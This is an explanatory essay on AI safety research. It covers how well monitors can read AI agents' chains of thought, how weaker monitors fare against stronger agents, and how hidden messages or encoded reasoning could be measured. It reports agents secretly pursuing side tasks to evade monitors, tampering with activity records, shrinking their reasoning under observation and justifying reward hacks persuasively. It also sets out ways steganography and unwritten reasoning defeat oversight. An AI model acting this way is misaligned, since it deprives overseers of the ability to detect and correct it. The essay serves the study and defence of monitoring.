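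According to OpenAI, architecture has an effect of its own. A looped Transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces the next token, so it can take more reasoning steps without writing. draganover cites press reports that Astra is a looped Transformer. If so, part of its 40-minute result may come from the loop, and Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning must pass through the written text would apply much less strongly to Astra than to the models they had in mind.

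### Can a model choose what its reasoning shows?

Results on controllability were much more reassuring at the start of 2026. In March, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere released CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, in subjects such as science and programming, with an instruction about how to reason. A model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought, reason only in lowercase, or add a given word to the end of every sentence of its reasoning. The controllability score is the fraction of chains of thought that obey the instruction.

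OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their chains of thought. The frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the instructions, and they often remarked in the chain of thought that they were breaking them, then continued to do so. They were far better at controlling what they wrote for the user. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a summary by the researchers, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 2.7% for its reasoning and 61.9% for its final output.

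Controllability rose somewhat with model size and fell when models reasoned for longer. Length might matter because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. If a model has a 5% chance of slipping in every thousand words, and the slips are independent, it gets through 20,000 words without a slip 36% of the time and 50,000 words 8% of the time. AISI's December results fit this pattern, since recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

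Models' difficulty in controlling their chains of thought helps a monitor only if their slips are informative. CoT-Control counts a chain of thought as a failure if it contains a single capital letter, but a monitor learns nothing about the model's plans from that letter. A model can also obey an instruction to avoid a word and still hide very little. Someone who reads a page about "the structures that carry the genes" will know that it is about chromosomes. OpenAI acknowledges that the test could overestimate or underestimate controllability for reasons like these. Leaving something out is also a different skill from writing it in a code that only some readers can understand.

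It was also unclear whether the low scores reflected a real limit or a lack of practice. METR (2026) tried fine-tuning models (a short round of extra training) on ReasonIF, another test in which models must follow instructions about their reasoning. Controllability on CoT-Control rose by 5.9% on average. The two tests overlap a little, but the average rise was still 5.0% when METR removed the instruction type they most clearly shared, using uppercase letters. So training seems able to fix part of the weakness. METR couldn't tell whether the gain would carry over to agents working over many steps.

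Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, has a less certain effect. In the March study it lowered controllability. The score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten while it trained on maths. But in November OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, and so can training on text that other models wrote. Both findings can be true. Training that rewards only correct maths answers gives a model no reason to practise shaping its reasoning, whereas a broader mix of tasks might give it one. More reinforcement learning therefore may not keep controllability low, although the March result alone might have suggested that it would.

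OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model could be very good at unwritten reasoning and still write all its reasoning down. OpenAI still concludes that as developers scale models up, the models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

### When nobody asks the model to hide anything

In the AISI and CoT-Control experiments, the researchers told the models to leave something out. The results measure what a model can do when it tries, and AISI has given no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI says that an ideal test would use models that have developed harmful goals on their own and would check whether the models hide those goals from a monitor. Such models are hard to obtain, and one that hid its goals well would be hard to identify.

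There is some evidence about what models do without such instructions. According to 凤凰网, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. The models in the March study became slightly better at controlling their reasoning when researchers told them about monitoring. Neither result establishes a motive. An agent that gives its monitor less to read may be holding something back, or it may have learned that people prefer a tidy record.

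Models also suspect they are being tested when nobody has told them so. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. It is therefore risky to infer a model's ordinary behaviour from its behaviour in tests, even when the test doesn't instruct it to hide anything. A model that expects to be examined might behave better or write less than usual, so the error could go in either direction.

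Evidence from real work is sparser and somewhat more encouraging. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but they reasoned about it openly, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered its reasoning. Claude was similarly open in the BrowseComp runs, where nobody had asked it to decrypt the answers or to hide doing so.

Companies can count some of these events in deployment more easily than others. A company can find agents that use tools in unexpected ways by searching its logs for downloads and decryption programs, and then publish a rate, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp. A search can't find unwritten reasoning. If an agent's chain of thought is two lines long, the company can't tell from the log whether the task was easy or the agent did most of its thinking without writing it down.

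## How well can a weaker model monitor a stronger one?

What a company learns from a log also depends on which model reads it, and that model is often weaker than the agent, mainly because weaker models are cheaper. Developers often run cheap monitors on most activity and keep stronger ones for riskier work, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), grading one coding session cost $0.04 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and $0.42 with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. For a million sessions a month, a company would pay $40,000 with Gemini and $420,000 with Claude.

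Speed matters when the monitor has to approve each action before it runs. A 20-second check adds 33 minutes to a task with 100 actions. Small models usually write faster, but they can still take longer if they write more. In Apollo's rough timings, Gemini 3 Flash took a median of 36 seconds with its thinking set to high, while Claude Opus 4.7, which reasoned only briefly, took 20 seconds.

The other reason is that a developer doesn't yet know whether its newest and most capable model has harmful goals. If it does, a second copy used as the monitor may share those goals and let the first copy's actions pass. An older model has a longer track record but is weaker. Even without harmful goals, related models tend to make the same mistakes. Apollo measured how far each model's severity ratings were from a reference rating, and found that these errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models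 and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Some companies accept these costs and risks, as OpenAI does with its internal coding agents. But when a company trains a model stronger than all earlier ones, every monitor it already trusts is weaker than that model.

### An idea from training

Research on weak models supervising strong ones began with the question of how people could train models much smarter than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied an analogy in which a small model took the place of the human supervisor.

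The OpenAI team fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

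"Weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the student's, and "strong ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the student recovers 15 of the 30 points between the small model and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5.

With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the team added a training term that strengthened its confidence in its own predictions. Results were much worse when the student had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting.

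Burns and colleagues expected the student to surpass its supervisor because a large model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels only have to draw out that skill rather than teach it. But a very weak supervisor's labels may fail to do even that. In image-recognition experiments, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

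A PGR of 80% does not mean that a weak monitor would catch 80% of a strong agent's harmful actions. In training, the student sees thousands of labels and can learn the right rule even if some of them are wrong. When a monitor misjudges a single action, there are no other labels to make up for the mistake. If it misses the faulty weather adjustment in the depot report, the report goes out. A company could instead use weak labels to train a strong model as its monitor, the kind of safety classifier Burns and colleagues hope for, but it would then have to trust that model.

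### Ninety caught, ten thousand false alarms

We can measure how well a monitor does by its detection rate (the share of harmful actions it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it flags).

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of the harmful ones. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred points to a harmful action. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

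The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

When harm is this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps the people who check alerts far more than raising the detection rate does. A perfect detection rate would add only ten real alerts to the 10,000 false ones.

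A second monitor can help. Suppose a stronger model with the same two rates reviews only the flagged actions and makes mistakes independently of the first monitor. It flags 81 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alerts are real. It misses nine harmful actions that the first monitor caught, but the company pays to run the stronger model on only 1% of the activity. This calculation is too optimistic if both monitors come from the same model family and share blind spots.

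Some alert rates in deployment are far below 1%. OpenAI's internal monitor read tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to IT Brief UK. That is at most one alert per 20,000 sessions, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. But these figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many harmful sessions both the monitor and the employees missed.

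### How much do size and thinking time help?

To measure detection, researchers need tests in which they know what the agent did. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published 13 such evaluations, covering 24 environments, in December 2025. Some add a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and the monitor looks for one of them in the agent's reasoning. A third kind gives the agent a chance to misbehave in a way that the researchers can check afterwards.

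A weak monitor did better against a strong agent when it had more time to think. The extra time helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought, presumably because this gave it more evidence to work through. The team also found that a developer can make monitoring easier by replacing a large agent that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer and performs equally well, though this uses more computing power overall.

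Scores in these tests are based on the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. This stops a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything, but it hides how much false alarms matter when harm is rare. A monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms gets 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises the product only to 0.90, although the people who check alerts in the example above would have 100 false alarms to review instead of 10,000.

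The test labels can also be wrong. Some coding tasks have limits that are supposed to be impossible to meet without cheating. One required a program of at most 96 characters, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid one in 93. If the test counts every success as cheating, a monitor that correctly clears this program loses points.

Apollo Research compared 16 models as monitors. The team had a model insert failures, such as leaked passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions, then asked each monitor to rate the severity from 1 to 10 across 2,904 sessions. Apollo compared each monitor's ranking of the sessions with a reference ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match exactly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.90. Three small models with their thinking switched off scored between 0.67 and 0.72.

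Thinking raised the small models' scores by 0.06 to 0.09, but they still scored well below Opus 4.8. Thinking made almost no difference to the strongest monitors. Apollo suspects this is because its format required every monitor to write a detailed justification, so even a monitor with thinking switched off did some reasoning as it wrote.

A cheaper way to improve a weak monitor is to add a different model. Averaging the ratings of two cheap models often beat using a single expensive one, and one such pair cost $0.044 per session. Asking the same model twice helped much less, because repetition evens out random errors but not consistent ones, such as always being too lenient about deletions.

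Apollo's reference ratings came from a chain of models that knew which failure the team had inserted. The ratings matched the researchers' judgement in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. But a monitor scores well in this test by agreeing with other language models, and all of them might be wrong about the same thing.

### METR's side tasks

METR varied the strength of both the agent and the monitor. It gave agents a main task, such as looking up a vote count on Wikipedia, and secretly asked them to do a side task without alerting the monitor. There were six main tasks and nine side tasks. The monitor saw the main task and a transcript of the agent's work and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set the alarm threshold for each pair of models so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs without a side task.

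METR ranked the models by their time horizons on mainly software tasks. Models with longer time horizons caught more as monitors and succeeded unnoticed more often as agents. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's predicted the result fairly well. Agents tended to succeed unnoticed more often at a ratio of 4, such as a two-hour agent horizon and a half-hour monitor horizon, than at a ratio of 1.

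METR counted an agent as having "got away with" a side task if it finished the task and the monitor raised no alarm. A stronger agent can raise this count by finishing more side tasks, even if it is no better at avoiding notice. METR therefore also compared the monitors' catch rates on only the runs in which the agent finished the side task.

Access to reasoning made a large difference for one agent. Averaged over all monitors, the catch rate for GPT-5 was 52% without its reasoning and 80% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had the full reasoning of GPT-5 but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain the smaller gain. (These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026. Its earlier ones showed a much larger gain for GPT-5, from 30% to 88%.)

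These averages include old and weak monitors, so they understate what a good monitor can do. As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run on the longer and more obvious side tasks. It did worse when the agent could do most of the side task in its unseen reasoning and had only a short answer to write down. METR doubts it is fair to expect a monitor to catch some of these runs.

Many of the failures were errors of judgement. All but the weakest monitors usually noticed behaviour unrelated to the main task, but they often accepted an innocent explanation for it. Apollo saw the same thing in a session where an agent that should only have fixed a bug and written tests ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it 2, because the bug fix worked and nothing had crashed. GPT-5.5 rated it 7. Sonnet's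 rating is what Anwar, Bakker and colleagues call an elicitation error, because the monitor had the information but misjudged it.

METR's study is small, and few of its agents made a serious effort to hide what they were doing. The thresholds are also imprecise, because with 120 innocent runs, a 5% false-alarm rate depends on about six of them. Even 5% is high, since it would produce 50,000 false alarms among the million actions above.

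### When more to read makes a monitor worse

A better procedure might help a weak monitor that can't be replaced. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared five procedures with five monitor models on two types of task. In direct monitoring, the model reads the agent's record and judges it. Other procedures involve questioning the agent or having models debate its conduct in front of a judge. In a blind debate, the judge sees only the debaters' arguments, not the agent's record.

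The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31, so its AUC with direct monitoring was at most 0.69. GPT-5 did well with direct monitoring alone. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, improved less than GPT-4o under every procedure.

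The paper concludes that better procedures mostly benefit stronger models, though its results for these three models suggest that the mid-strength model gained most. GPT-5 had little room to improve, and GPT-4o-mini may have been too weak to use the help.

Blind debate also had the best average across all the models, which is surprising because it gives the judge the least evidence. The reason seems to be that an agent's reasoning can mislead the judge. This happened on reward-hacking tasks, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. The agent may sincerely explain why its shortcut was reasonable, and a judge that reads the explanation may accept it.

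*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* also found that monitors often do better with less information. It proposes having one monitor pick out the relevant excerpts from the record and another score only those. On one set of sabotaged coding tasks, this raised the detection rate of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, by 16.8 percentage points. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* reports that a better monitor design let weaker models oversee stronger agents. The workshop paper's pessimistic conclusions about weak monitors may therefore apply more to debate and questioning, which demand a lot of the judge, than to procedures that make the monitor's reading easier.

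These findings seem to conflict with those of METR and OpenAI, whose monitors did better when they saw the agent's reasoning. The effect depends largely on what the reasoning contains. An agent that writes that it is about to do the side task gives the monitor direct evidence, but a plausible defence of what it did may mislead a weaker monitor. A company can find out which is more common by testing its monitor on the same records with and without the reasoning.

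### Oversight as a chess rating

A company that plans to rely on weaker monitors would like to predict how they will do against agents that don't exist yet. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrow the Elo system, which chess players use to turn results into ratings. If the agent has a rating E_A and the monitor a rating E_M, the monitor's chance of winning is:

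p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_M)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. If the agent is 400 points ahead, the monitor wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one oversight game. The team measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They propose that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum ability, a model plays very poorly and small gains in ability don't help. Above the minimum, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as possible, after which further ability adds nothing.

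They checked this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by adding 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models' results roughly followed the three stages, with a plateau once the models had found the best strategy.

The team then had models play four games that resemble oversight. In each, one model tried to get away with something and another tried to stop it.

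- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers tried to identify one hidden enemy. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster.
- In Debate, a judge had to decide which of two debaters was right. Better models made better judges, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat.
- In Backdoor Code, one model added a hidden flaw to a program and another inspected the code. The attackers improved with ability much faster than the inspectors.
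- In Wargames, a fictional AI tried to escape from a fictional company. The monitor improved with ability and the escaping AI mostly did not.

In Backdoor Code, which looks like the most worrying result for monitoring, stronger models won more often because their altered programs worked more often. Among the programs that worked, a stronger model's flaw was no more likely to get past the inspector. The same complication applies to METR's count of unnoticed runs. The flaws in Backdoor Code were also simple, and people could often see them at once.

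Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to study oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with an 80% chance each give 64% overall. For an agent 400 points above the first monitor in general ability, the calculated chance of success with the best number of stages was 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate figure is less encouraging because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

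These percentages don't predict how well real monitors would do. The games are artificial, the models acted deceptively only because their prompts told them to, and the calculation treats the stages as independent. The method is more useful than the percentages, since a developer could fit the same lines to its own agents and monitors and see which side improves faster.

### Is it the gap or the monitor's own ability?

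If the success of monitoring depends only on the gap in ability between monitor and agent, a company can keep monitoring effective by improving its monitors as fast as its agents. If it depends more on the monitor's own ability, a monitor that is good enough today will remain so however strong the agents become.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) presents its result as one about relative strength, but the ratio of time horizons would predict success even if relative strength had no special importance. Against any given opponent, a better monitor catches more and a better agent evades detection more often, so the ratio is bound to correlate with the outcome. A cleaner test would keep the ratio fixed while making both models stronger.

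Some of the weak monitors' failures were unrelated to the gap in ability between monitor and agent. Almost a quarter of the transcripts were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo to read, and METR counted these as cases where the monitor found nothing suspicious. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have failed on these transcripts even if a very weak agent had produced them. GPT-4o-mini's poor results in the workshop study also suggest that a monitor needs some minimum level of ability, though the study tested too few models to show what that level is.

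In the Elo model, the monitor's chance of winning can fall or rise as both sides improve, even if the gap in their general ability stays the same. Suppose the agent's skill at a game rises by one point for each point of general ability, and the monitor's rises by half a point. They start with equal skill at the game, so the monitor wins 50% of the time. If both then gain 400 points of general ability, the agent is 200 points ahead at the game and the monitor's chance falls to 24%. If the two rates were swapped, it would rise to 76%. The gap in general ability alone determines the monitor's chance only when both sides' skill at the game rises at the same rate, which didn't happen in any of the four games.

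In the counting game, a player who moves first and knows the strategy can't lose, even to a far more intelligent opponent. Some monitoring tasks are close to this, so the gap between monitor and agent may not matter. Once a monitor can recognise a command that deletes a customer database, greater intelligence doesn't help an agent make that command look harmless. The weather correction in the depot report is different, because the monitor has to understand the statistics about as well as the agent does, and a stronger agent may choose a method the monitor has never seen.

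A monitor first needs a minimum level of ability. Beyond that, the gap between monitor and agent matters more as judging the work gets closer to redoing it. A company should check that its monitor can read a whole log and judge the plain cases correctly, and test it again whenever the company upgrades the agent. Most of these monitors only had text to read, so the results reflect their judgement and not the effect of missing tools or keys.

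### The fourth of five conditions

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give monitor strength a place in a wider framework. They list five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning.
2. People can read it.
3. It reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
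4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. The chain of thought helps the monitor more than the agent's actions alone would.

The first three conditions concern the agent. The first is less likely to hold for models that can do more reasoning without writing it down. The fourth covers the monitor's strength, its independence from the agent, and its resistance to misleading arguments. Davies and Bearman propose measuring the fourth by the share of harmful behaviours the monitor misses, and the fifth by how much detection improves when the monitor can read the chain of thought. In METR's test of GPT-5, the monitor missed 20% of harmful behaviours, and reading the chain of thought improved detection by 28 percentage points.

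A weak monitor can make the fifth condition seem to fail when the fourth is the one that fails. In METR's study, adding the agent's reasoning made transcripts too long for some of the weakest monitors to read in full. A developer who tested only those monitors might conclude that the chain of thought was of little use. It is harmless if the chain of thought adds little because a very good monitor already catches nearly everything from the agent's actions.

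Reported detection rates therefore mean little unless the developer also reports which monitor it tested. Davies and Bearman ask developers to disclose any important differences between the monitor they test and the one they use daily. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some detection results, but the companies use different tasks and set-ups, so outsiders can't compare the results directly.

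The framework leaves out coverage, the share of agents' activity that the monitor sees. If a monitor with a 90% detection rate reads only half of the million actions, and the 100 harmful ones are spread evenly, it catches 45 of them.

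## How is hidden content in a model's output defined and measured?

The encrypted depot report is visibly unreadable, so a monitor can flag it or request the key. A message hidden inside a report that reads normally gives no such warning. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) explains that steganography means hiding both a message and the fact that there is one. The traditional method is to make small changes to an innocent picture, recording or text. A language model can instead write a new text with the message already in it, without needing an original to change.

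Hidden content is hard to measure because a text that hides something well looks the same as an ordinary text. Files that a monitor failed to open are easier to measure, since a company can count them.

### The prisoners' letters

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden reads every letter they exchange and would stop any in obvious code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. For an AI system, the warden is the monitor, and the prisoners are the agent that writes a text and whoever acts on it. The writer and the reader can be the same model, if it hides a message in its chain of thought for its own later use. Researchers call this encoded reasoning.

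Christian Cachin gave the warden's problem a statistical form. Call the probability distribution of innocent letters P0 and that of letters with a hidden message P1. A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if:

D(P1‖P0) ≤ ε

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(P1/P0) over letters with a hidden message. When the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the method is perfectly secure, so no statistical test can help the warden, however much computing power he has.

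For example, suppose 60% of innocent letters mention the weather, 50% of letters with hidden messages do, and the letters don't differ in any other way. The divergence is about 0.02, using natural logarithms. If half of all letters have hidden messages, the warden's best strategy is to stop the ones that don't mention the weather, which is right only 55% of the time. But if he gets a bundle of 100 letters that are either all innocent or all have hidden messages, he can classify it correctly about 84% of the time by counting how many mention the weather. A small ε therefore protects a short exchange much better than a long one.

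Cachin's warden can run any test, however much computation it takes. In 2002 Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn defined security against a warden with limited computing power. Their definition requires only that the two kinds of letter be computationally indistinguishable, as pseudorandom strings are from truly random ones. A method can therefore be secure even if its letters differ a great deal from innocent ones, as long as finding the difference takes more computation than the warden can do.

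### Nobody has a sample of innocent reasoning

Both definitions compare suspect text with innocent text, so an auditor applying them needs to know what innocent text looks like. This is feasible for some channels. For example, the random noise in a camera's pictures depends on its sensor, and anyone can measure it by photographing a blank wall many times.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that requiring a sample of a model's innocent reasoning is circular, because the auditor must first sort the innocent examples from the others, which is the problem the sample was meant to solve. Using a sample from another model doesn't help much, because ordinary reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

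Researchers have often asked a second model whether a piece of reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. The legibility score that Emmons and colleagues gave to scrambled reasoning is one example. This method works for text that looks scrambled, but it can miss hidden content in normal prose and flag strange prose that has an innocent cause.

Some methods produce text with exactly the same distribution as innocent text, so a warden who only compares distributions can't detect them, even with a perfect reference sample. Language models make these methods more practical because a sentence in ordinary prose can continue in many ways.

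### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues don't need innocent samples because they look at what a text enables its readers to do. The prisoners want to escape, and a hidden plan is useful to them only if it changes what they do. If a text contains hidden help, a reader that knows the code should do better at some task than a similar reader that doesn't.

The method goes as follows:

1. The sender, which is the model under suspicion, writes a text Z.
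2. The auditor chooses an auditing task. This consists of some background X, questions with known answers Y, and a scoring rule such as accuracy.
3. Two readers attempt the task, once with only X and once with both X and Z. The receiver knows the code, if there is one. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it.
4. The auditor subtracts each reader's score without the text from its score with the text.

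The results, I_rec for the receiver and I_sen for the sentinel, are a form of V-information that uses the task's own score in place of log-probabilities. The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

The normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose one of the parcel company's agents writes monthly summaries of the depots, and another uses them to schedule vans. The company suspects that the first agent hides information in the summaries about which of two big customers the second should favour. It sets up a test in which it knows the favoured customer, and asks each reader of the summaries to name that customer.

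| Reader | Accuracy without the summary | Accuracy with the summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver (the scheduling agent) | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 35 points. Dividing it by 45 gives a normalised gap of 0.78, so the sentinel misses 78% of the help the receiver gets from the summaries.

The normalised gap makes it easier to compare tasks with different scoring rules, but it is unreliable when the receiver gains little. If the receiver gained two points and the sentinel one, the normalised gap would be 0.5, although a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. An auditor should publish both gains along with the normalised gap.

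In the example, a single hidden bit that identifies the favoured customer is enough to produce a large gap. A long hidden serial number would produce no gap, because it doesn't help anyone answer the question. The measure therefore misses watermarks, the hidden marks that a provider can put in a model's text to identify its origin, although a classical test might find them.

The classical account is a special case. Suppose the auditing task is to decide whether a letter has a hidden message, when half of all letters do. The receiver always knows, so it gains 50 percentage points over guessing. In the weather example the warden gains 5 points, which makes the normalised gap 0.9. Anwar and colleagues prove that in this setting the normalised gap always equals one minus the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here that distance is 0.1, the difference between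 60% and 50%.

### Code words for coin flips

Current models are not very good at steganography, so the team planted hidden content to check whether the measure responded to it. In the first test, the receiver read its own plain reasoning about maths and other problems, and the sentinel read a copy with some words in a simple cipher. When both readers were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were.

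A smaller sentinel produced negative gaps when few words were in cipher. It was already worse at the problems, so it gained more than the receiver did from reading the reasoning. A difference in ability can distort the result in either direction, and subtracting each model's score without the text doesn't fully remove the distortion.

In the second test, models had to track a coin through a series of flips. The team trained one model to reason in plain words, one to use two code words for heads and tails, and one to use four. Each model then served as receiver and as sentinel. When the same model filled both roles, the gap was about zero. The table shows three of the other pairs, with some sentinel gains calculated from the published ratios.

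| Receiver uses | Sentinel trained on | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Plain words | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Two code words | Plain words | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |

In the last two rows, the sentinel faces two unfamiliar code words, but the gaps are very different. Perhaps a sentinel that knows half of a code can work out the rest from context. An auditor therefore has to test the monitor to find the gap, because the number of code words the monitor doesn't know isn't enough to predict it.

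In the third test, which was closer to a real concern, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher about programs with a planted flaw. The auditing task was to find the input that triggered the flaw. The gap grew as the model practiced the cipher more. Surprisingly, it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, which is newer and generally stronger. The GPT-4.1 sentinels may have found the cipher easier to guess because they were related to the receiver, or GPT-5 may have been more reluctant to do the task.

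The choice of auditing task matters as much as the choice of sentinel. In the team's Rot13 experiment, the same texts produced almost no gap when the task was to predict answers, but a large gap when it was to spot remarks about being in a test.

### When everyone can read the code

Some models pass on information in ways any competent reader can detect. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then predict each decision from its summary alone. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant was accepted. They rewarded the model for a negative tone about English applicants and a positive tone about Welsh ones, and penalised any mention of nationality.

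The model learned to predict about 90% of decisions correctly. Comparing only income with expenses would give about 70%, so the summaries were clearly conveying something else. But the receiver and an untrained sentinel both predicted about 88% of decisions from the summaries, and the sentinel gained more from reading them because it was less accurate without them. The summaries didn't help either reader name the applicant's nationality.

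By the team's definition, this is not steganography, because every reader can interpret the tone. That seems right, but a zero gap would give a bank little reassurance, because the model was discriminating by nationality and neither reader could recover the reason from the summary. A monitor would have to compare many applications with their outcomes to find it. The code may also not stay public. In an earlier version of this experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that a model with much more training moved from tone to a private code, which did produce a gap.

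### What an auditor needs

According to Anwar and colleagues, the method works only if three conditions hold. The auditor must be able to intercept the text and give it to several readers. The auditor must also be able to observe the readers' actions safely, for example by having the scheduling agent plan its vans in a simulation. And the hidden content must have an effect before the test ends. If the summaries contain a hidden instruction to favour a customer from next January, a test that covers only December's schedule will not detect it.

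The team thinks ordinary chains of thought meet all three conditions, since an auditor can save them and replay them to any model. An agent that works for weeks in a company's live systems is a harder case, because the company would need to simulate those systems and wait for the effects.

The auditor also has to guess what the hidden content is for. If the summaries hide a password and the auditing task is about customers, the measured gap is zero. The team recommends running a set of tasks that cover known threats. A receiver could also underperform on purpose to close the gap, but to do this convincingly it has to match the sentinel's score, which is difficult if it doesn't know which sentinel the auditor is using.

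The sentinel's mistakes can also create a gap. In a later experiment, the team planted six codes in loan summaries and found gaps of 27 to 52 points. The largest gap was partly due to the unfamiliar style of the summaries with that code, which led the sentinel to approve nearly everyone and get only 48% of decisions right. When the team asked the sentinel to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell to about 35 points.

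A gap doesn't prove that the agent meant to hide anything. The compressed depot report would produce a large gap if the receiver had an interpreter and the sentinel could only read, even though the agent was just saving space. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying increasingly capable sentinels. If the gap disappears, the first sentinel was probably just too weak, but if it persists, deliberate hiding becomes more likely.

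### Rewriting the reasoning

Anthropic tests its models with a different method, which comes from Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), where "scratchpad" means the chain of thought. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had published tests for encoded reasoning as of April 2026.

Roger took 10,000 correct pieces of maths reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model paraphrase them in a standard style. He then fine-tuned one copy of the base model to imitate the original reasoning and another to imitate the paraphrases. If Claude had been storing useful information in its wording or layout, the paraphrases should have lost it, and the second copy should have done worse. The two copies scored almost the same on the MATH benchmark.

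Two other copies did poorly. One had learned to answer with an empty scratchpad, and the other to count from 1 to 3,000 before it answered. Claude therefore relied on the content of its reasoning, not just on the extra computation that writing more text allows.

Roger points out several ways in which the test could go wrong:

- The paraphrase might leave a code intact, or change it so consistently that a model could learn the new version.
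- A code might have helped the original model find good visible reasoning during training. The second copy would then inherit the benefit without needing the code.
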